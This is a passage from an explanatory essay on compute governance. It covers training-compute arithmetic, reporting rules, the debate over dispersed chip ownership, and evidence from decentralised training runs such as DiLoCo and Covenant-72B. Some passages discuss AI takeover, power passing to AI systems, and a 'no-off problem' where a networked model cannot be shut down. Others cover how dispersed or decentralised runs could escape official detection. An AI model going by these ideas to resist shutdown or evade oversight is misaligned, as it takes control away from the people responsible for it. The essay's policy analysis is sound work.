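# Dispersed ownership of AI compute and the tracking of dangerous training runs

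## What do governments look at when they try to catch dangerous training?

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee artificial intelligence through computing power, or "compute", a term that also covers the chips that supply it. Governments that have adopted or proposed rules for this purpose worry, among other things, about dangerous training runs, which could produce a model able to contribute to catastrophic harm, either because people misuse the model or because its developers lose control of it. The rules are based on the assumption that large training runs happen in a few large places that officials can know about. Some people want to spread compute among many owners so that no company or government can dominate AI. If they succeed, officials may be unable to detect the runs that most concern them. How much harder detection would become depends on what officials look at now and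 on what "spread" means.

### What a training run is

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed formula for combining them. The parameters start out more or less random, so the model is useless at first. During a training run, chips process data in small batches. For a language model, the data is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token. The chips compute the model's prediction (the forward pass), then calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass). Next, they shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The chips repeat these steps batch after batch for weeks or months.

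Thousands of chips share this work when the model is large, and they have to keep exchanging results so that they all use the same version of the parameters. Developers have therefore traditionally put the chips in one building and connected them with very fast cables. Newer low-communication methods make this less necessary by having separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form.

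Governments watch training because it is much harder to watch what happens to a model afterwards. A finished model is a file, which its developer may publish or a thief may steal. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the first full case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They estimate that running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, which nobody is likely to notice. For some harms, such as producing the design of a new pathogen, one copy is enough. They therefore argue that governments need rules on the development of AI as well as its use, at least for the worst risks.

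### How big a run is, and how many chips it needs

The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The total is to the speed as miles are to miles per hour.) A simple rule gives the total for most language models:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass uses about twice as many, which adds four. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, gives this count, which omits a smaller term that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training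 took about 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 FLOP.

Compute estimates for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, depend on which parameters are counted. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that tabulates the compute behind recent open models, counts only the active ones. For Trinity Large, with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, that gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give a figure about thirty times higher, above the European Union's legal threshold of 10^25.

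The second formula turns a total into a number of chips, and it matters more for oversight, because chips are what an inspector could find:

**chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × seconds)**

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip keeps up in practice; the rest is lost while the chip waits for data and for other chips. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines allow AI developers to use the same relation in reverse, calculating their total compute from the chips they ran. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, whose top speed in the Commission's examples is 989 trillion FLOP per second, or about 10^15. At 40% utilisation, each chip in a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 2,900 chips, and a run of 10^26 needs about 29,000.

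These figures depend on the assumptions. A developer who can wait 200 days needs half as many chips, and the 2,900 falls to about 2,300 at the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples. Better chips also reduce the number needed, so analysts count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of who holds the world's AI chips, converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds on 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic. By that measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

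A training run's power draw depends on how many chips it uses. Sastry and colleagues put the draw of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, the smaller run would draw 3.7 megawatts and the larger 37, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The larger figure is roughly what 30,000 American homes use.

### Why compute looks like a good handle

Sastry and colleagues begin their case by contrasting chips with data, algorithms and finished models, which are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Chips are physical objects that an official can find (they are detectable), that someone can withhold from a user (excludable), and that anyone can count and look up the speed of (quantifiable). They also come from very few suppliers. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces.

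Compute is also worth tracking because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance on its training task improves predictably with more compute. Developers have responded by using much more of it. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up most of the difference by buying and linking more chips, which made training visible.

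Training compute is still a rough proxy for danger. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2 in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the same work. AlphaFold 2 was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP and beat all earlier methods of predicting protein structure. A rule that caught every model trained with that much compute would catch many harmless ones. They also mention that several people who wrote the original paper worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how AI is regulated, and they call suspicion for that reason healthy.

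The supply of AI chips still looks tight. Epoch AI gives Nvidia over 60% of all AI compute. That is lower than the "over 90%" that Sastry and colleagues gave for data-centre graphics chips, partly because Epoch AI also counts Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. The fast memory that AI chips need comes from three major suppliers, which are all effectively sold out according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

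A training run of 10^26 FLOP is still a big industrial job, but it no longer stands out against the world's stock of chips. In 2024, Heim and colleagues could still write that tens of thousands of advanced chips "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide by the end of 2025. The 29,000 chips in the larger example are less than 0.2% of that. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), enough for about sixty such runs at once if it did nothing else. Such a run can still be found mostly because few parties hold that many chips and the chips sit close together, both of which dispersal could change.

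Even when chips are concentrated, governments need to know more than where the data centres are. Sastry and colleagues concede that most large data centres hold ordinary computers, that a determined owner might build one underground, and that a satellite picture of a roof does not show which model, if any, is being trained beneath it. Some critics reject the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that one of them, Mueller, considers AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he thinks unrealistic at best. That seems overstated while so few companies hold most of the chips, but it would be a much better objection if ownership were more dispersed.

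### Who has to report what

Officials mostly put duties on those closer to the chips instead of watching the chips directly. These duties can fall on the developer of the model, the company that rents out the chips, or the owner of the hardware.

A compute threshold is a total of training FLOP above which a developer has legal duties, such as notifying the authorities or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, and a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26. Developers estimate the total themselves. The European Commission accepts either of the two formulas above, or another method, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Because a threshold gives officials only the developer's declaration, they need information from someone else to find developers who don't declare their runs.

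Know-your-customer (KYC) rules get that information from the compute provider, a company that rents out chips, usually through the cloud. The provider must establish who its customers are and, in some versions, what they are doing. These rules can cover much of frontier AI development, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. As Heim and colleagues explain, a provider can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out, all without reading the customer's files. A cluster that serves a chatbot to the public has constant traffic, whereas a training cluster typically reads data stored locally. Inferring the kind of work from these usage patterns is called workload classification. When a developer uses its own chips, however, there is no provider to supply this information.

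Cluster reporting covers that case because it applies to whoever has the hardware. The 2023 order required companies to declare the existence, location and total power of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, had network links above 100 gigabits per second, and was in a single data centre. At the rounded speed used above, 10^20 operations per second takes 100,000 H100s (fewer if one counts low-precision operations). Such a cluster would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The 29,000 chips that could do the same run in 100 days were well below the reporting threshold, so this rule would have missed some of the runs covered by the order's training threshold, even if all the chips were in one data centre. A chip registry, which Sastry and colleagues discuss as an international scheme, would go further and record who holds each chip and every transfer.

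### Three things that "dispersed" can mean

Dispersed compute can involve many owners, many sites, or the lack of a coordinator. People tend to conflate these conditions, but they don't have to occur together, and they weaken different tools governments use to detect dangerous training.

The political argument is about dispersed ownership, in which legal control of chips is divided among many independent holders, wherever the chips are located. Ownership is currently becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Dispersed ownership would mainly cause problems for know-your-customer (KYC) rules, because a customer could rent from many small providers, each of which would see only part of the customer's computing use. It would not necessarily change training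 much, though, since a thousand owners could all lease their chips to the same developer.

In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a single run across several distant data centres, all of which it may control. Large developers already do this, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. This makes cluster reporting less effective, because a rule about single data centres does not cover the combined number of chips across sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) makes the broader point that many compute rules depend on the authorities knowing about large clusters.

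Having no coordinator is the most radical of these conditions. In decentralised training, many parties contribute chips to one run and no single organisation is in charge. A compute threshold then doesn't clearly apply to anyone, because no particular party is responsible for adding up the run's compute or reporting it.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) sort training runs by how many parties contribute compute and how many places the compute is located in. They give an example of each combination where they can.

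| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One contributing party** | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| **Many contributing parties** | ? | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

The scheme is useful, but it does not quite measure ownership or coordination. It defines a "party" as whoever brings compute to the run, so OpenAI counts as one party for GPT-4.5 although cloud companies own nearly all the chips it uses. The scheme also has no separate axis for coordination. It places INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents, in the decentralised corner, yet Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol is fully decentralised so far. A run with many contributors can still have an organiser whom a regulator can contact.

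Kryś and colleagues treat a single site with many owners as hypothetical and say little more about it. It seems technically possible. A group of universities or small countries could each own some of the racks in a shared data centre, with the chips as close together as in any other. A weaker form of joint ownership already exists. According to Epoch AI, outside investors or builders share ownership of some of xAI's data centres and will do so at Meta's planned Hyperion site, though in those cases one company still uses the chips. Even with many independent owners, a run of 10^26 FLOP at one site would need about 29,000 H100s and draw 37 megawatts there.

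## What does spreading compute protect against, and what does it expose?

People who want compute spread among many owners are mostly worried about concentrated power. They think advanced AI could let a company or a government stop needing everyone else, and that this would be bad even if the AI worked perfectly. Opponents worry that if more parties can train a dangerous model, one of them is more likely to do so. Both worries can be right, and a lot depends on how many owners each side has in mind. Spreading compute could mean five competing developers or a chip in every home, and officials trying to track dangerous training runs would have a very different job in each case.

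### The political case

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make the most direct argument for spreading chips. At present, they say, powerful people need ordinary people. A government without willing citizens has no economy and no army, and a company that needs skilled staff has to pay them well. If AI can do the work instead, governments and companies lose that reason to look after anyone. (The name is a play on the "resource curse", the tendency of states that live off oil to neglect their citizens.)

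*The Intelligence Curse* proposes to head off catastrophes with technology, spread AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions. To spread AI, Drago and Laine want cheap open models that anyone can run and adapt, training runs that separate groups can carry out together, and better tools for people to build their own clusters. Eventually they hope for "a GPU in every home" (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). So they want both wide access to models and dispersed ownership of chips, with millions of owners.

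Drago and Laine's precedent is the personal computer, which turned computing from a tool of large bureaucracies into one that strengthened individuals and start-ups. One weakness of the comparison is that computers got smaller after the 1970s, whereas AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, as *All Watched Over* (2026) notes. Drago and Laine admit that good GPUs are very expensive, and that running a model is cheap partly because a provider can pool requests from many users. A home GPU would give its owner privacy and some independence, but probably not much bargaining power against a company with a million GPUs.

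Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, share the premise but think that power could pass to AI systems themselves, and not only to a small group of people. Companies and governments that keep people in charge may lose out to rivals that don't. Nobody has to plan this. Each company hands over a few more decisions to keep up, and a state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less need of its voters. (As *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out, accounts like this assume that AI keeps improving without interruption.)

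Dispersed ownership may not prevent people from losing influence to AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state gains leverage over people who depend on it for income, which is a good reason for people to own productive assets, including chips. But they also think people could keep collecting income from capital while losing any real say in the economy. A thousand small owners would face the same competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI as five big ones, and might be less able to resist it. The remedies Kulveit and colleagues list are measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human control, and keeping whole economies and states in line with what people want. A society could pursue all of these with many chip owners or few, so their argument supports dispersal only indirectly.

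Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's 2025 report on coups covers a faster threat, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. In *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the report, Davidson suggests that the best first step for someone who wanted to take over the world might be a coup in whichever country leads in superhuman AI. His safeguards include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, disclosing what the systems can do, monitoring what they are doing, and preventing insiders from tampering with training. The report also recommends that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, and that governments avoid a single central project unless other risks make one necessary.

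None of this requires breaking up the ownership of chips. Several rival developers would be enough if outsiders could check on them. Davidson also thinks that many of the same safeguards help against a takeover by AI. People who accept this version of the political case should therefore want more oversight of large developers, and that oversight is easier when there are few of them.

### The case for keeping the number small

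The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for the other side in 2019. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless societies get much better at preventing it. He argues that at present, states cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably act together on global problems, and people's motives vary enormously. If a technology lets a small group cause mass destruction easily, someone will probably use it. The encyclopedia article *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes him saying that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, there is "some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action".

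Bostrom describes an extreme form of prevention in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers respond to whatever an AI flags as suspicious. He offers it mostly to illustrate what prevention might take. Drago and Laine treat it as a proposal and reject it because they don't trust whoever would run it. *The Intelligence Curse* favours technical defences, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and using AI to rewrite insecure software. It also calls on governments to make DNA synthesis companies check who their customers are. It isn't obvious why someone who accepts this know-your-customer rule for DNA should object to one for people who rent ten thousand chips.

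Well-meaning developers can also cause a catastrophe. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". When any member of a group can take an action alone, it happens as soon as the most optimistic member decides it is worthwhile, even if everyone means well and most of the others think it's a mistake. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose judgment is badly off. They advise each member to give weight to what the others think before acting, which five developers who know one another could probably manage but a hundred strangers would find much harder.

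The same arithmetic lies behind both arguments. If each of n parties has a chance p of causing a catastrophe over some period, each avoids it with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one party causes a catastrophe is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If the chance is 1% per party, the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%, with five parties and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, with a hundred. For a hundred parties to be as safe as five, the chance per party would have to be about twenty times lower, at 0.05%. The 1% is only an example, since nobody knows the real figure, and the formula's assumptions don't fit real owners very well.

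This calculation treats the parties' risks as independent. But developers use similar methods, so they may all be safe or all be dangerous. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that current methods can't cause a catastrophe, and a one in ten chance that they can, in which case each party has a 10% chance of causing one. The average risk per party is still 1%, but the total risk from a hundred parties is now about 10% instead of 63%, because there is a 90% chance that none of them can cause a catastrophe. With five parties, the total falls only from 5% to 4%. Shared uncertainty therefore weakens the case against dispersal quite a lot. Competition also makes the parties' risks dependent, but it could strengthen that case, because developers who fear that rivals will overtake them may cut corners, so adding parties could raise the risk from each.

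Owners also differ in how dangerous they are. If 95 owners each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and five reckless ones each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 46%. Without the reckless five, it is 9%. Officials would gain far more from finding those five than from cutting the number of owners at random. This favours customer checks over concentrating compute in fewer hands, provided the checks can tell who is reckless.

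For chips, the most important assumption is that every party could cause the catastrophe, but most chip owners couldn't. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 8,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A million households with one chip each therefore add nothing to n unless they pool their chips, and a working pool adds only one party. How far n rises depends on how many owners have enough chips to train alone.

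Drago and Laine want to spread open models as well as chips, and the models would probably raise n much more. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone who can get the few dozen chips it may take to run a copy could misuse it.

The formula also assumes that every attempt succeeds, but *The Intelligence Curse* argues that a rogue AI would find it harder to take over a world where many other people also have capable AI. If defences stopped 95% of attempts, a hundred parties would pose about the same risk as five parties with no defences against them. Drago and Laine accept that their argument depends on AI not improving itself extremely quickly. The argument also seems weaker for engineered pandemics, where a single release might be enough and defenders have to protect everybody.

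### Could decentralisation make AI safer?

Alexander Long (2024) goes further than the political writers, arguing in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that decentralised training would lower the overall risk from advanced AI. In his scheme, protocol learning, many parties train one model together and own it in proportion to the computation each contributed. The parameters stay divided among the participants' machines, so nobody ever holds a usable copy of the whole model, and people can run it only through the network.

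Long thinks this would be safer for several reasons. Developers would have less reason to race, since joining the largest pool would be better than competing with it. Small countries could own part of a leading model and have a say in its design. The data and methods would be public, so users wouldn't have to worry about hidden dangerous behaviour. And because nobody could copy the whole model, removing its safeguards would require the agreement of other participants.

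The argument about racing works only if the pool is larger than any company's clusters, and volunteers have never come close to providing that much compute. Long reports that Folding@home, a protein-simulation project that runs on donated computers, peaked at 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second in 2020, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could theoretically perform about 300 times as many. He concludes that participants need to be paid, and points out that Bitcoin mining, which does pay, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for Meta's chips.

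That shows payment can attract a lot of electricity, but Bitcoin mining uses no floating-point arithmetic, so its specialised machines can't train AI models. The big developers have also grown. Epoch AI attributes 1.7 million H100-equivalents to OpenAI. At an H100's 700 watts each, they would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, five times as much as Meta's purchase. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any improvement that decentralised training produces.

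Long's scheme might not spread power very far either. He would let companies contribute their own data centres in return for ownership, and he admits that participants with more compute would have more influence. If the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute joined, they could own most of the shared model.

Long's safety arguments depend on technology that he hadn't shown how to build. Publishing the data and methods would tell outsiders a lot about a model, but it wouldn't guarantee that no one had tampered with it. Long warns that participants may send false updates to sabotage a model or change its behaviour, and says there is not yet an effective way to prove that updates to the largest models are genuine. He also leaves for later work the details of how to stop anyone from reassembling the model.

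Long calls the greatest long-term risk of his own scheme the "no-off problem". A few people can order a data centre to cut its power, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold all its parts, and they have a reason to stay because they are making money from it. Outsiders could wreck a dangerous training run by repeatedly joining it and contributing bad updates, but only if the network is poor at checking contributions, so better protection against sabotage also makes the network harder to stop in an emergency.

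The best reply to Long comes from Kryś and colleagues, who compare such a network with an ordinary open model. Anyone can download an open model, but running it at scale still takes specialised chips, which usually sit in large data centres where officials can intervene. A fully peer-to-peer network might leave officials with no obvious place to intervene and nobody to hold responsible. Decentralisation could also protect people and countries from losing power, so Kryś and colleagues don't conclude that it is bad overall. They think governments may not need to act if decentralised models stay well behind the best ones and defences improve.

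A run of the kind Long describes might be easy to see, because its organisers would publish the data and methods and recruit participants openly. Officials would mainly lose the power to stop it. In the abstract of the workshop version, *Position Paper* (2024), Long concedes that decentralisation "circumvents centralized governance efforts". Someone with something to hide would have no reason to publish anything, so the openness of Long's scheme is weak evidence of how visible other decentralised runs would be.

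Long also has a commercial interest in the answer. He wrote the paper at the start-up Pluralis Research. Kryś and colleagues report that Pluralis had raised $7.6 million by 2025, out of about $145 million raised by the most prominent companies working on decentralised training. Five months before the paper, in the company post *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), he gave the goal as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the big developers. The post lists changing the "safety profile" of existing models among the useful things that smaller networks could do along the way, which is in tension with the paper's claim that decentralisation would protect safeguards. None of this makes his arguments wrong, and companies with large data centres have an interest in the opposite conclusion, but it is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't stand to gain.

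### What each side would have to show

Supporters of dispersal would have to show how much more abuse of power it prevents than a few competing developers would. A simple calculation suggests that the first few competitors matter most. Suppose that anyone who controls a large share of AI compute has a 10% chance of trying to seize power, and that success takes more than half of all compute. A single holder then poses a 10% risk. With five equal and independent holders, at least three would have to try together, and the chance that three or more are willing is under 1%. Going from five holders to a hundred could therefore lower the risk by less than one percentage point.

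This calculation overstates the protection that five holders provide, because real holders aren't independent. The five companies with most of the chips are all American, so one government might be able to command them all. Dispersing chips across countries would reduce that risk more than dispersing them among American companies. The calculation also leaves out the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which can happen without anyone attempting a coup. Supporters of dispersal could reasonably base their argument on either point, but they would then need to explain why owning chips would give people a lasting say.

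Their opponents would have to show how many dangerous runs officials can stop now and how many they would miss if ownership were more dispersed. If each party again has a 1% chance of attempting a dangerous run and officials stop 90% of attempts, the risk is 0.5% with five capable parties and 9.5% with a hundred. If dispersal also reduced the share that officials stop to 50%, the risk from a hundred parties would be 39%, about four times as high. But the 90% is a generous guess. If officials would miss most dangerous runs even with compute concentrated in a few companies, dispersal could reduce detection by much less, and most of the added risk would come from the larger number of parties able to train a dangerous model.

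## Can a dangerous model be trained on scattered chips?

Small owners can train a dangerous model only if they pool their chips, and a pool is useful only if the training run can tolerate slow connections. Researchers have found ways to train over such connections, and large companies already use several data centres for a single run. Groups that pool chips over the internet are far behind. Their largest run with published figures used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the European Union's threshold, and produced a model roughly as good as one that Meta released in 2023.

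### Why training normally needs fast links

Developers usually split a training run across chips with data parallelism. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch. The backward pass gives each group a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every parameter. After every batch, the groups must average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way.

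Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean on home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second. Suppose the participants allow ten minutes for each exchange. They have to send one gradient and receive another, and each number in it takes 32 bits, so:

**largest model ≈ (60 million bits per second × 600 seconds) ÷ (2 × 32 bits) ≈ 560 million parameters**

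Epoch AI rounds this to 600 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on about 235,000 batches, and a ten-minute exchange after each one would take more than four years in total. But each exchange for a model of that size would take about eight days on a home connection, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

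Delay is a problem as well as capacity. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in the Transformer news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that every extra connection along the route adds a fixed delay, and that light travels through fibre-optic cable at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. He thought training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. Nobody has come close so far, but the methods for coping with slow links have improved a lot.

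### Exchanging less, and less often

Most of these methods build on Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, who wanted to train one model on several groups of chips with poor connections between them. Their method works in rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, 500 in the main experiment.
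3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these movements and use the result to update the shared model, carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates. Then the next round starts.

The copies drift apart during a round, so this isn't mathematically the same as ordinary training and could easily have produced a worse model. But with eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters, Douillard and colleagues cut communication 500-fold and got a slightly better model than ordinary training did with the same data and compute. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training.

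These models were very small, though, with at most 400 million parameters. Adding sites also soon stopped helping much. Training on 64 sites used eight times as much compute as training on eight, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Sites can also send less in each exchange by rounding every number to fewer bits (quantisation) or sending only the largest changes (sparsification). Each site records what it left out and adds it to later messages, so small changes get through eventually. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined all these methods in the largest run so far. Each site sent one change in 64, using 14 bits for each (2 for its value and 12 for its position), where an ordinary exchange would send every change at 32 bits. This made each message about 146 times smaller (64 × 32 ÷ 14). The sites also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so total traffic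 fell more than 4,000-fold.

Slow sites can still hold up fast ones if all of them have to finish each round together. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this requirement. A central synchroniser updates the shared model, one portion at a time, as soon as a minimum number of sites have reported. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and slower sites pick up the new version when they can. The team found that the resulting models were about as good as those from ordinary training. This is distributed training in the strict sense, since somebody has to run the synchroniser.

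### What is lost as sites are added

The best evidence on how scattering a run affects model performance comes from another Google paper, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). It compares the loss (the error in predicting the next token) of models trained with the DiLoCo method and models trained the ordinary way on the same amount of data, across a range of model sizes. In the table, a "site" is a group of chips with its own copy of the model.

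| Model size | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of sites and shrinks as models get bigger, which favors training large models this way. But with four sites, the penalty was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion, possibly because Charles and colleagues predicted the best settings for the larger model instead of searching for them.

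Making up the 1.1% penalty in loss takes roughly a quarter more compute, because doubling the compute in these experiments reduced the loss by only about 3%. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight takes 1.5 times as much compute. Its estimate is higher partly because it compares eight sites with the same method at one site, which works slightly better than ordinary training. If every further eightfold increase in sites also multiplied the compute by 1.5, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one. A run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP would then take about 170,000 H100s for 100 days, compared with 29,000 at one site. Nobody has tested anything like 10,000 sites, so the real penalty could be much larger or smaller.

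Memory is a more immediate obstacle for small owners. In all of these experiments, every site had to hold a complete copy of the model. For a large model, this requires a server with several of the best chips, so a household with one graphics card can't take part, however good its connection.

### What people have trained over the internet

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on three models trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary data centres. The table shows results on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores about 25%. The FLOP totals are calculated using the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

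| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

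The first two models trained over the internet performed poorly. INTELLECT-1 did little better than guessing on this test, and Epoch AI puts its overall ability close to that of an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a similar amount of compute. Consilience did no better than guessing, though its developers were still training it. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that decentralised models underperformed others of their size, which was fair at the time.

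Covenant-72B, which was trained on scattered chips, matched Llama 2 on MMLU with a little over half the compute, although it did worse on some other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning. These results come from Lidin and colleagues, who trained the model, but they have published it, so others can check them. They also admit that the comparison isn't controlled. Training data has improved since 2023, which probably helped Covenant-72B, and a well-funded company could have done much better with the same compute in 2026. Still, the result shows that scattering a run of this size need not ruin the model.

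The chips were not scattered very widely, however. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but the system used updates from no more than 20 at a time, and 17 on average. At eight chips each, 20 participants would have 160 chips. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

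Lidin and colleagues report download speeds of no more than 500 megabits per second, which doesn't seem to fit these timings. Even after compression, each participant's update would be about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at that speed would take about ten minutes. Either the connections were faster than the paper reports or some of the transfer happened outside the 70 seconds. The run is therefore weak evidence that home broadband would be enough.

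Covenant-72B also relied on some central points. Anyone with the right hardware could join, and a blockchain (a shared public ledger) handled the rewards. But a validator scored the updates and chose which ones to use, and participants exchanged them through storage run by a single company, Cloudflare. Officials who wanted to stop such a run could probably have started with the validator or Cloudflare.

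Several groups have claimed larger models, usually measuring size by parameter count. 0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, but does not give the number of tokens or FLOP. In April, the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz (2026) reported in *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a far bigger run. Three months later, *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026), an article in favour of decentralised training, still gave the 72-billion-parameter run as the record.

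A model's parameter count can overstate what its developers achieved if they barely trained it. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a training run for a 100-billion-parameter model that stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. The run used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of INTELLECT-1's total. At its average speed, training on as many tokens as Covenant-72B was trained on would have taken nearly four years.

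Orion-100B's developers split the model into 16 parts and put each part on a single chip, instead of giving every participant a complete copy. Every batch passes through the parts in turn (pipeline parallelism), so no chip has to hold the whole model, but participants must constantly exchange data. Even after the developers compressed this data 64-fold, the chips trained at only about 65% of the speed they would have reached side by side. One organisation rented all 48 chips, in five American data centres. Cruz leaves mixed hardware, untrusted participants and home computers for later work.

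Pluralis, the company where Alexander Long developed protocol learning, also splits models between participants. Brukhman reports that in June 2026 Pluralis ran training for an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of GPUs of different types. This setup is closer to Drago and Laine's idea of a GPU in every home, but the model is much smaller.

### Will decentralised runs catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that used in frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close around mid-2031.

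Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last. Five and a half years of 20-fold growth would multiply the compute in decentralised runs about 14 million times, and the available comparisons suggest nothing like that much room:

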